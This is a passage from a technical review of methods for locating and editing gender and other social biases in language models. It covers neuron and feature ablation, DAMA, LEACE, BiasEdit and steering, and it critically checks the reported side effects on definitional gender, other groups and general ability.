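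Removing the education features selected by attribution also cut gender bias in occupations by 9.7%, more than removing the features chosen for gender did, so the gender features weren't especially specific to gender. The strongest attribution features in the name tasks were active on dates, numbers, code and technical writing. Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formality that the model associates with competence and then with demographic groups. They could also be features that help the model follow a rigid list format. Removing the features selected by attribution raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, which fits this second reading.

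The results also depend on word order. When the model had to write the label before the word, ablating gender features still reduced bias but also made name recognition worse. With this order, every ablation of race features increased race bias and lowered name recognition.

The best evidence for a useful edit comes from the 240 Winogender sentences where the pronoun conflicts with the occupation's usual gender, as when "he" refers to a nurse. Attribution raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6% and overall accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%, so the model relied more on the stated pronoun and could still resolve pronouns in general. But the other three methods also raised accuracy on these sentences to at least 78.3%, even though one of them, intersection, had not reduced gender bias in the occupation lists. Shan and Mueller didn't ablate random features for comparison, so it is unclear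 how much the selection of features contributed.

### Independent or entangled

Shan and Mueller describe their results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the summary of findings, they call stereotypes and legitimate recognition mechanistically independent for both gender and race. But in the discussion, they call race bias deeply entangled with the recognition of demographic groups, mainly because the results for race varied widely between methods.

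Variation between methods is weak evidence of entanglement. One race edit cut bias by a third and barely affected name recognition. Another, which used correlation on occupations, lowered name recognition from 94.9% to 81.1% without reducing bias. If bias and name recognition depended on exactly the same components, the edits could not have produced both results, so they support at least partial separation.

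Intact name recognition after the edits also doesn't show that the model uses independent mechanisms to recognize names and to stereotype occupations. The two best edits removed the features that ranked highest for labelling names, and the model could still label names. Either other components supplied the same information, or the ranking didn't identify what the model needed for the task.

### Why the two studies disagree

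Veloso and Schütze tested whether a model still identifies a sister as female, while Shan and Mueller tested whether it can still label the gender of "Mary". In GKnow's results, circuits for names transferred worst to the other categories. This suggests that names are the kind of gender knowledge least likely to be damaged when an edit removes a stereotype. Shan and Mueller didn't test words like "mother" or "actress".

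The two studies also ablated different components, neurons in one and dictionary features in the other. If "nurse is female" and "mother is female" are separate directions that share neurons, zeroing neurons would damage both, while zeroing features could spare one. This would explain the disagreement, but the features that Shan and Mueller removed mostly responded to technical text, so it is doubtful that they isolated the stereotype.

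The choice of score probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Shan and Mueller counted correct labels, which change only when a different answer becomes the most likely one. Veloso and Schütze also measured probabilities, which reveal smaller changes. With 10 neurons zeroed, Llama still preferred the expected answer on 98.9% of definitional prompts, down from 100%, so the edit would look almost harmless by Shan and Mueller's measure. With 50 neurons zeroed, the figure was about 90%.

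Finally, the edits differ in strength. An edit that changes three answers about occupations is unlikely to damage much else, so a fair comparison would need edits that remove the same amount of stereotyping. The models also differ. Shan and Mueller tried to include Llama, but the available dictionaries gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

### An experiment that would decide it

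Gemma-2-9B is the natural choice for directly comparing neurons with features, because it has usable dictionaries and researchers can also ablate its neurons. The search for components should start from occupations alone, contrasted with a neutral word such as "person", so that definitional gender doesn't affect the selection. For both neurons and features, researchers would then increase the number ablated until the average logit difference between "she" and "he" after stereotyped occupations had halved.

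The same logit difference would then measure the effect on "mother", "actress", "Mary", and "the nurse" followed by "he". Logit differences avoid the ceiling that makes Llama's two drops hard to compare, and their sign shows whether the model still favors the right gender. Random components and components chosen for an unrelated task would serve as baselines, and the test should include both prompt orders.

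If both edits also halved the preference for "she" after "mother", the two kinds of gender would be entangled in a way neither method can undo. If only the neuron edit did so, the entanglement would be in the neurons rather than in the model's underlying directions, and Shan and Mueller's optimism would be justified. Repeating the ablations only at the noun's position, before the model has chosen a pronoun, would show whether the two kinds are also entangled before the final step that produces "she".

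## Editing the parts that were found

Ablation removes a component's whole contribution, including whatever it does for grammar or definitional gender. Researchers who have located a bias can choose gentler edits:

- They can retrain the component on balanced text. This requires no theory of how the component works, but it does require suitable text.
- They can calculate which directions in the component's weights carry the bias and remove only those. The edited model then runs exactly as before.
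- They can remove a direction from the activations while the model runs. They can adjust or undo this at any time, but they have to apply it to every input.
- They can train a second network to produce the weight changes.

### Retraining only the located heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, searched GPT-2 Small for attention heads that bring gender information to the final word of a prompt, where the model chooses a pronoun. They used the profession prompts from Vig and colleagues and compared three search methods:

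- Causal mediation analysis supplied the ten heads with the largest indirect effects.
- ACDC supplied the attention heads in the circuit it found.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learns a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 144 heads. It looks for about ten heads that together change the pronoun as much as possible and the model's other predictions as little as possible.

Five heads appeared in all three sets, and most of the selected heads were in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues found their strongest heads in the middle layers, but they patched attention weights on coreference sentences. Patching only at the final word also favours late heads, since it can't detect an early head that passes gender information to a word in between.

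Chintam and colleagues then retrained the selected heads on 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The table shows averages over five training runs. The three bias columns give the share of stereotyped choices, where 50% is ideal.

| Parts retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 63% | 84% | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 59% | 60% | 82% | 34.2 |
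| Last four attention layers | 58% | 60% | 81% | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 58% | 61% | 83% | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 56% | 62% | 82% | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 55% | 62% | 81% | 27.8 |

(The paper lists the same averages for the ACDC heads as for the mediation heads on all seven of its measures, although the two sets differ, so one row may be a copying error.)

Retraining the located heads reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, while retraining random heads did not. This is the study's best evidence that locating the heads helped, but the gain is only two or three percentage points. On WinoBias, retraining random heads worked slightly better. Perplexity rose by about the same amount for both, so locating the heads did not make the edit less harmful. Retraining the last four attention layers did as well or better on WinoBias and the profession prompts, with the smallest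 rise in perplexity, so for those two measures it was enough to know roughly where to retrain.

### Removing directions from MLP weights

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, edited the MLPs of Meta's first Llama models with a method called DAMA. Their bias score separates stereotypical from definitional gender. It uses existing ratings of professions on both scales, from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Lifeguard", for example, scores 0 by definition and 0.6 by stereotype. They then fit

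P(he) − P(she) = *a*ₛ · (stereotype rating) + *a*_f · (definition rating) + *b*

A good edit would bring *a*ₛ to zero and leave *a*_f alone.

To locate the bias, they added noise to the profession word and restored one MLP's output at a time. In the 7B model, restoring had the clearest effect in layers 0 to 5 at the profession and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word. They chose to edit the later group because it seemed to carry less definitional gender. For each layer, DAMA works as follows:

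1. Run prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and record the vector *u* that enters the MLP's output matrix *W* at the last word. The MLP adds *Wu* to the residual stream.
2. For each prompt, use gradient descent to find three replacement outputs for the MLP, which make the model predict "he", "she" and "they". Penalize replacements that change predictions on unrelated prompts. Then subtract the mean of the three, so that only their differences remain.
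3. Find the directions in *Wu* that best track these differences, using a regression method called partial least squares. Put the strongest ones (256 in the 7B model) into the columns of a matrix *B*.
4. Calculate the projection *P* = *I* − *B*(*B*ᵀ*B*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ, which removes everything that lies along those directions.
5. Replace *W* with *PW* and move to the next layer.

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited layers 21 to 29 of the 7B model's 32 layers. The table shows each measure before and after the edit. The WinoBias gap is accuracy on stereotyped sentences minus accuracy on anti-stereotyped ones, in percentage points.

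| Llama | Stereotype, *a*ₛ | Definition, *a*_f | WinoBias gap | WinoBias accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 59.1% → 57.3% | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 70.5% → 66.4% | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 71.0% → 63.7% | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 73.3% → 71.1% | 19.5 → 20.1 |

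The edit almost eliminated the stereotype coefficient in the 7B model, but it also cut the definition coefficient by 88%. The larger models show the same pattern. In the 13B model, for example, the stereotype coefficient fell by 45% and the definition coefficient by 37%. Some of these decreases could be due to the difference score, which also shrinks when a model predicts fewer pronouns.

The narrower WinoBias gaps aren't all improvements either. WinoBias has equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so the accuracy on each half can be calculated from the table. In the 30B model, the gap narrowed because accuracy fell more on stereotyped sentences (from 89% to 77%) than on anti-stereotyped ones (from 53% to 50%), where stereotypes mislead the model. In the 7B and 65B models, accuracy on anti-stereotyped sentences rose by 2 to 3 points.

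On StereoSet, the rate of stereotyped choices fell by 2.4 to 2.8 points in all four models. General ability changed little in the 7B model, but the 65B model's accuracy on the easier of two science question sets fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also used LoRA to train the 7B model to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each profession. This lowered the stereotype coefficient by 39% and the definition coefficient by only 18%, so it separated stereotypical from definitional gender better than DAMA did. It also lowered stereotyped choices on StereoSet to 62.9%, compared with 69.3% for DAMA. But perplexity almost doubled, to 51.1.

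### Protecting definitional gender

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues replaced DAMA's partial least squares with LEACE, a formula that removes every linear trace of a label from a set of vectors, so they no longer had to choose the number of directions in advance. They also ran the prompts with 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to find directions that track definitional gender. The new method, 2DAMA, keeps a direction if its link to stereotypical gender is very weak compared with its link to definitional gender.

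The second-to-last column of the table shows how much stronger the definition is than the stereotype, and the last column shows perplexity. Llama 3's perplexity can't be compared with the other models' because Llama 3 uses a different vocabulary.

| Model and edit | Stereotype | Definition | WinoBias gap | Definition ÷ stereotype | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.311 | 33.6 | 1.33 | 21.3 |
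| DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 22.9 | 1.45 | 23.8 |
| 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 22.9 | 1.46 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 | 1.32 | 19.7 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 | 1.62 | 19.7 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 | 1.73 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 | 1.27 | |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 | 1.87 | |
| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 | 1.49 | |

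2DAMA preserved more definitional gender than DAMA with LEACE in all three models, but it left more of the stereotype. The ratio between the two, which shows whether the protection was selective, improved slightly in Llama 2 13B, hardly changed in the 7B model, and got worse in Llama 3, where 2DAMA mostly made a weaker edit. Accuracy on science questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

The 13B model also shows the limits of editing a located set of layers. In the 12 edited MLPs, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype and 54% to 69% of the covariance with definitional gender. Yet the stereotype's influence on the pronoun only halved, from 0.244 to 0.119. The remaining influence must reach the output through routes the edit didn't block, such as attention heads, unedited layers or nonlinear traces.

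The argument for protection is stronger in translation because German and Czech mark the gender of most professions, so a translator has to use any clue to the person's gender in the English text. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained for translation, using prompts that ask for a German or Czech translation of a sentence about a profession. In the table, the stereotype gap is the difference in how accurately the model inflects professions for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped genders. The male–female gap is the difference in that accuracy between men and women. COMET is an automatic score for the quality of translations from English.

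| Language and edit | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, none | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 |
| 2DAMA | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
| 2DAMA, more protection | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 |
| Czech, none | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 |
| 2DAMA | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |
| 2DAMA, more protection | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 |

Without protection, the Czech edit reduced the stereotype gap by about 5 points but increased the male–female gap by almost 16. More protection brought the male–female gap down to 7.2. In German it overcorrected, making the model more accurate for women than for men.

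Stereotypes in different languages also seem to share some directions. Editing with German prompts reduced the Czech stereotype gap to 15.1, compared with 17.2 when editing with Czech prompts. The exact sizes are uncertain because the German gap is 14.4 in this comparison but 22.6 in the main results, for what appears to be the same edit.

### Removing a direction while the model runs

DAMA multiplies an MLP's weights by a projection, which has the same effect as projecting the MLP's output as the model runs. Projecting the residual stream itself also removes the unwanted component that earlier layers added.

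Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit to the activations prevents every linear classifier from predicting a label from them better than a constant guess if and only if it gives every class the same average activation. Of the edits that meet this condition, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this works. The first number tracks stereotypical gender and the second tracks health care.

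| Word | Original | First number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| secretary | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |
| doctor | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| mechanic | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, −2) |

The female-stereotyped words average (1, 1) and the male-stereotyped words average (−1, −1). Setting the first number to zero leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a classifier could still predict gender from the second number, which represents health care. Gonen and Goldberg found the same kind of problem in debiased word embeddings.

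LEACE subtracts the overall mean, which is zero here, and rescales the space so that the words are equally spread in every direction. It then removes the direction that separates the two averages and reverses the rescaling. For these four words, the whole calculation reduces to

(*x*, *y*) → (0, *y* − *x*)

Both classes now average (0, 0), and the difference between health care and other work is intact. A perpendicular projection along the line between the two averages would also make them equal, but it would double the mean squared distance the words move, from 2 to 4.

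The same edit damages words that are gendered by definition. If "mother" is at (2, 0), LEACE moves it to (0, −2), the same point as "secretary" and "mechanic", which removes its gender and also moves it away from health care. Chintam and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to want gender removed from every word, so anyone using run-time erasure must also decide where to apply it.

The unavoidable damage depends on how closely stereotypical and definitional gender align. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, a perpendicular projection that removes one leaves the other with √(1 − ρ²) of its length. With ρ = 0.9, removing the stereotype would leave only 44% of definitional gender. Another linear edit could preserve definitional gender completely, but it would have to magnify part of the activation, including any noise there, by 1/√(1 −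 ρ²), or about 2.3 times for the same ρ. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), SPLINCE adds this kind of protection to LEACE by also requiring the edit to preserve the activations' covariance with a chosen task.

Real activations rarely average zero, which creates another problem. Suppose every number in the example were 5 higher, so that "nurse" is at (6, 8) and the class averages are (6, 6) and (4, 4). Removing everything along the line between the averages would move "nurse" to (−1, 1) and centre all the words on (0, 0), far from the values that later layers normally receive. Affine concept editing, from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), adds a reference value back:

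*v*′ = *v* − proj(*v*) + proj(*r*⁻) + α(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the two class averages, and proj gives the part of a vector along the line between them. With α = 0 the edited activations centre on *r*⁻, and with α = 1 on *r*⁺. For gender, the natural choice is halfway, α = 0.5, which adds (5, 5) back. "Nurse" then moves to (4, 6), the same point as "doctor", which doesn't move.

The paper used this formula to control when models refuse requests and found that it stopped one model from producing nonsense. Other researchers have since applied it to hiring decisions. LEACE avoids the same problem by subtracting the mean before it projects. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasure with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE in which the activations already have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction.

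### Training a network to make the edit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, trained small editor networks to change a model's weights. An editor receives the gradient of a debiasing loss and produces a change to the output matrix of an MLP. The debiasing loss compares the model's predictions for a stereotyped sentence and its anti-stereotyped version:

*L*_d = KL(stereotyped ‖ anti-stereotyped) + KL(anti-stereotyped ‖ stereotyped)

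A second loss penalizes any change in the predictions for a nonsensical version of the sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". The editors minimize the sum of the two losses, with a weight on the second.

The table shows the rate of stereotyped choices on StereoSet's gender items, with the change in language score in brackets. It includes two projection methods. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect gender and projects out the direction the classifier uses. SentenceDebias projects out the main directions in which sentences differ when their gendered words change.

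| Model | Unedited | INLP | SentenceDebias | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.6% | 63.2% (−5.2) | 68.0% (+0.3) | 49.4% (−8.8) |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3% | 52.2% (−12.5) | 68.9% (−2.7) | 48.6% (−4.8) |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 69.2% (+0.4) | 68.4% (−0.6) | 46.2% (−8.8) |
| Llama-3 8B | 72.3% | 68.2% (−1.4) | 68.6% (−0.2) | 49.2% (−13.4) |

BiasEdit brought every model close to 50%, while the projections usually had little effect. Llama-3's language score fell from 95.8% to 82.4%, although Xu and colleagues say that BiasEdit has little to no impact on language ability. Llama-3's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The other models lost less than 1.5 points on each of the three general benchmarks.

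The penalty on nonsense sentences is essential. Without it, GPT-2 Medium had a nearly ideal bias score of 52.6%, but its language score fell by 52 points to 41%, which means it rated nonsense sentences as more likely than meaningful ones more often than not.

The bias results are also less general than they look. The editors calculate each weight change from a batch of the test sentences, so the scores don't show how well one fixed edit would work on new text. Xu and colleagues tried to test this by replacing the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words with synonyms. But the synonyms alone lowered unedited Llama-3's gender score from 72.3% to 45.4%, leaving little bias to remove. In Mistral, the edit moved the synonym score from 48.2% to 58.2%, further from the ideal of 50%.

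### Whether locating the bias helped

Zhang and colleagues organize their survey around locating components and then steering them, with localization as the diagnosis and editing as the treatment. This assumes that the best place to edit is where the tracing effect is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption for factual edits.

One experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, such as which country a university is in. For each fact, the researchers added noise to the subject's name and measured how much restoring the MLP outputs around each layer brought back the right answer. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP's output matrix, to make the model give a false answer, and repeated the edit at nine layers.

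The tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The tracing effect also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a stereotype. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. These results help address the possible objection that ROME left little variation to explain, since its success rate averaged over 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest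 that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has built up across many others.

Bias might be different, because a successful edit has to remove a preference without replacing it with another. The studies of bias give mixed evidence:

- In GPT-2 Medium, Xu and colleagues traced gender bias most strongly to the MLPs in layers 0 to 5. But across their four models, editing the first three blocks generally damaged language ability more than editing the last three, so they edited blocks near the end.
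- Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the last MLPs in Llama 7B slightly counteract the bias. When they extended DAMA to the last two layers, both bias and perplexity got worse, as the tracing would predict. However, they didn't report editing layers 0 to 5, where tracing had also found a clear effect.
- Chintam and colleagues' located heads beat random heads clearly on CrowS-Pairs but not on WinoBias.
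- In the image-and-text model that Zhao and colleagues studied, a layer's indirect effect was a poor guide to how much an edit there reduced bias.

None of these studies repeated Hase and colleagues' analysis for stereotypes. That would mean tracing several hundred professions one by one, applying the same edit at every layer, and checking whether the tracing effect predicts the fall in bias better than the choice of layer does. The analysis should also test how well each predicts the damage to words like "mother", since the layer where an edit removes the most bias may not be the one where it does the least damage.

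## Checking an edited model for side effects

When an edit lowers a model's bias score, the model may have stopped linking "nurse" to "she", which is the goal. It may also have switched to "he", lost the knowledge that mothers are female, become more biased about age or religion, or lost the ability to write a sensible sentence. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes with a single bias score, so they need a separate check for each.

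### Random edits of equal size

Almost any large disturbance changes a model's output, so researchers should check whether a random edit of the same size lowers the bias just as much. For an ablation, that means switching off the same number of randomly chosen components in the same layers. For steering, it means adding a random direction of the same length. The edit fails this check if its result falls within the range of the random results. Finding that range takes many random edits because their results can vary widely, as they did across Alam's random sets of attention heads.

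*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies errors caused by a cue in the prompt, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers. Steering with a learned direction corrected 7% to 20% of these errors and preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. The paper divides the share of errors corrected this way by the share corrected with a random direction at the same strength. A ratio near 1 would mean that the learned direction worked no better than a random one.

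In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models away from four families of bias, including the social stereotypes in BBQ, and cut the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. But they report in an appendix that steering along random directions reduced bias about as much as steering along the learned directions. The reduction is therefore poor evidence that the learned directions represent the biases.

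Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate generated texts for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect of a learned direction was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In such a model, a larger effect than that of random directions shows only that the learned direction affects something the model uses. A direction learned for an unrelated behaviour would be a stricter comparison, like the circuits for other tasks that Li and Subramani ablated.

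### Legitimate knowledge and other social groups

Researchers can check whether an edited model still handles definitional gender by testing it on words like "mother" and "actress", and on texts that call a nurse "he". The edit fails if the model gives the correct gender a lower probability than before, even if that gender is still the most likely answer. Veloso and Schütze's neuron edits failed in this way, while name recognition survived Shan and Mueller's best feature edits. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé separate this kind of damage to related properties from damage to fluency and unrelated abilities, because an edit can pass one test and fail the other.

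The edit may also change biases about other groups. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each run, they targeted one category of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and then tested the model on all four. StereoSet's combined score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of the 160 runs, and it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other categories.

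These figures don't necessarily mean that bias moved from one group to another, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, and it often fell in the targeted categories too. Edits aimed at profession lowered the profession score by an average of 3.16 points. The religion results are also noisy because that category has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the rate of stereotyped choices by 1.3 points and the combined score by up to 2.6.

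Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the correct answers to BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on the other categories. Overall accuracy improved for every category in every model. But on ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't give the answer, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and accuracy for sexual orientation and disability fell significantly in Llama 3.1 8B. Overall accuracy hid these losses because the models improved so much on questions that the text does answer.

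When a question is ambiguous, a model that picks any person is wrong, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. Half of the training questions had an answer in the text, so the training may simply have made the models more likely to pick someone. A check on other groups should therefore report how often the wrong answers fit a stereotype, as well as the accuracy.

### Reversed bias and misleading combined scores

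Chand and colleagues count any fall in the rate of stereotyped choices as a success, even if the edited model is now biased in the opposite direction, such as by preferring "he" for every nurse. A fall from 60% to 40% would count, although both rates are equally far from balance. By this measure, BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of runs, the most of the four methods, but it also had by far the widest range of changes.

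The combined score penalizes reversal but can hide other changes. The figures in this example are invented:

| Model | Language score | Stereotyped choices | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 | 60% | 64 |
| Bias removed | 80 | 50% | 80 |
| Bias reversed | 80 | 40% | 64 |
| Unrelated answers suppressed | 100 | 60% | 80 |

The second and fourth models have the same combined score, but the fourth is as biased as the unedited model. Its score improved only because it stopped assigning higher probability to nonsensical sentences than to sensible ones.

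*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports this kind of problem in real models. It compares steering in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with steering in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate score hid this difference.

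Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's activations point in more similar directions. A vector meant for stereotypes would then overlap with more of the model's other behaviours. Whether or not this hypothesis is correct, researchers should report the probabilities of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated answers separately, and repeat the check after fine-tuning, since a result from a pretrained model may not carry over.

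### General ability and fluency

The usual check of an edited model's abilities is to run it on standard benchmarks and look for a fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues' steering did little harm to Llama's accuracy but lowered Qwen's by up to 19 percentage points when they steered against biases in judgement. A fall in accuracy also needs to be compared with the effect of random edits, because patching random edges did about as much damage as patching the edges Prama and colleagues had linked to bias.

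Benchmark averages can miss damage that affects only some kinds of text. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Debiasing left GPT-2's scores largely unchanged, and three of four debiased versions of BERT scored only slightly lower than the original. The survey suggests that training on each task lets a model relearn what debiasing removed.

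Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, argue that such results underestimate the harm, because debiasing should mostly affect sentences about gender and occupations, which are a minority of GLUE. They applied three debiasing methods to BERT and scored it separately on those sentences. Two of the methods, counterfactual augmentation and dropout, also appeared in the DiFair study. The third, context debiasing, trains the model to make its internal vectors for occupations perpendicular to its gender information. The table shows the change in score, averaged over the nine tasks.

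| Method | All sentences | With female words | With male words | With occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Context debiasing | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

The loss on sentences with female words was 1.6 to 2.1 times the overall loss. As Kaneko and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a larger share of training sentences, the losses on gender and occupation sentences grew, but the overall score on two of the three largest tasks rose and fell without a clear trend. Swapping words can also teach a model falsehoods, such as "He gets pregnant".

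The size of the underestimate is unclear because some of the counts may be wrong. Kaneko and colleagues count male words in 5,371 of the 5,463 items in one question-answering task, which seems too many unless their search also matched "he" inside words like "the". With context debiasing, the score on that task rose by 0.25 points overall but fell by 0.06 on the items with male words. If the counts were right, the score on the other 92 items would have to rise by about 18 points. The reported scores may still be right, and the general pattern holds across all three methods.

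All three methods retrain the model, so the results don't directly measure the harm from editing a few components. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) found that two retraining methods reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than a debiasing prompt did, even when their strength was adjusted to remove the same amount of bias.

Fluency needs a separate check because multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warns that steering often degrades performance and that many papers underestimate this or don't measure it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring the change in perplexity on high-quality text. A rise in perplexity signals failure, but reading samples is also necessary because a model can write fluently about the wrong subject.

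Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, report such a failure in conversations. The neurons they targeted reduced bias more than random neurons did, so the edit passed the first check, but removing them permanently made answers shorter and less relevant. Their alternative multiplies the neurons' activations by a factor that changes with each turn:

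factor = σ(*S* + 0.8*C*)

Here *S* is the measured bias, *C* estimates how strongly the neurons preserve biased concepts across the conversation, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. In the published formula, more bias gives a larger factor, which suppresses the neurons less. Either the formula has the wrong sign or the stated explanation of how the method works is wrong.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

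Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is a good example of how to test for side effects because it ran every evaluation on every edit. It used 29 features chosen from a dictionary of about 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Many had labels related to bias, such as gender stereotypes, ageism and racism. Others concerned political views, neutrality, agreement, or less closely related topics such as Asian food.

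They steered each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. For each setting, they measured:

- nine types of social bias with BBQ
- political leanings on abortion and immigration, which bring the number of bias types to 11
- general knowledge with MMLU and medical question answering with PubMedQA.

Accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers called this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that it was about the same for all 29 features. They looked for effects on bias only within this range.

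The features' effects often differed from what their labels suggested. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The feature got its label because it activates on texts that discuss gender bias, which doesn't determine whether it makes the model's answers more or less biased. An anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed that share by only 3.9 points.

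Two features, "multiple perspectives" and "neutrality and impartiality", reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, "multiple perspectives" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no clear loss of BBQ accuracy. "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered accuracy, possibly because it made the model decline to answer more often, even when the text contained the answer.

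In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" with different amounts of steering on the gender bias awareness feature. Without steering, the model offered six completions, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. At a strength of 5, it gave a single completion with "she" and explained that nursing is historically female-dominated. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching. A strength of 5 is within the sweet spot, so steering that preserves the model's abilities can still make a stereotype more explicit.

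The appendix also compares steering with prompting. When the model was told to hold different views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. Prompting can therefore also have side effects on other topics, and Anthropic did not find either method clearly better.

The study doesn't test random directions or definitional gender, and its only evidence on fluency is examples. The researchers also sampled only ten answers per question, which made small effects hard to detect.

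Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, so the sweet spot and the two helpful features may not exist in current models. Later researchers have worked on the method's main problems. Arad and colleagues' distinction between input and output features helps explain why labels based on the texts that activate a feature are such poor predictors of its effects. *SteeringControl* (2025) turned the general design into a benchmark that separates the behaviour researchers steer from secondary behaviours that may shift with it.

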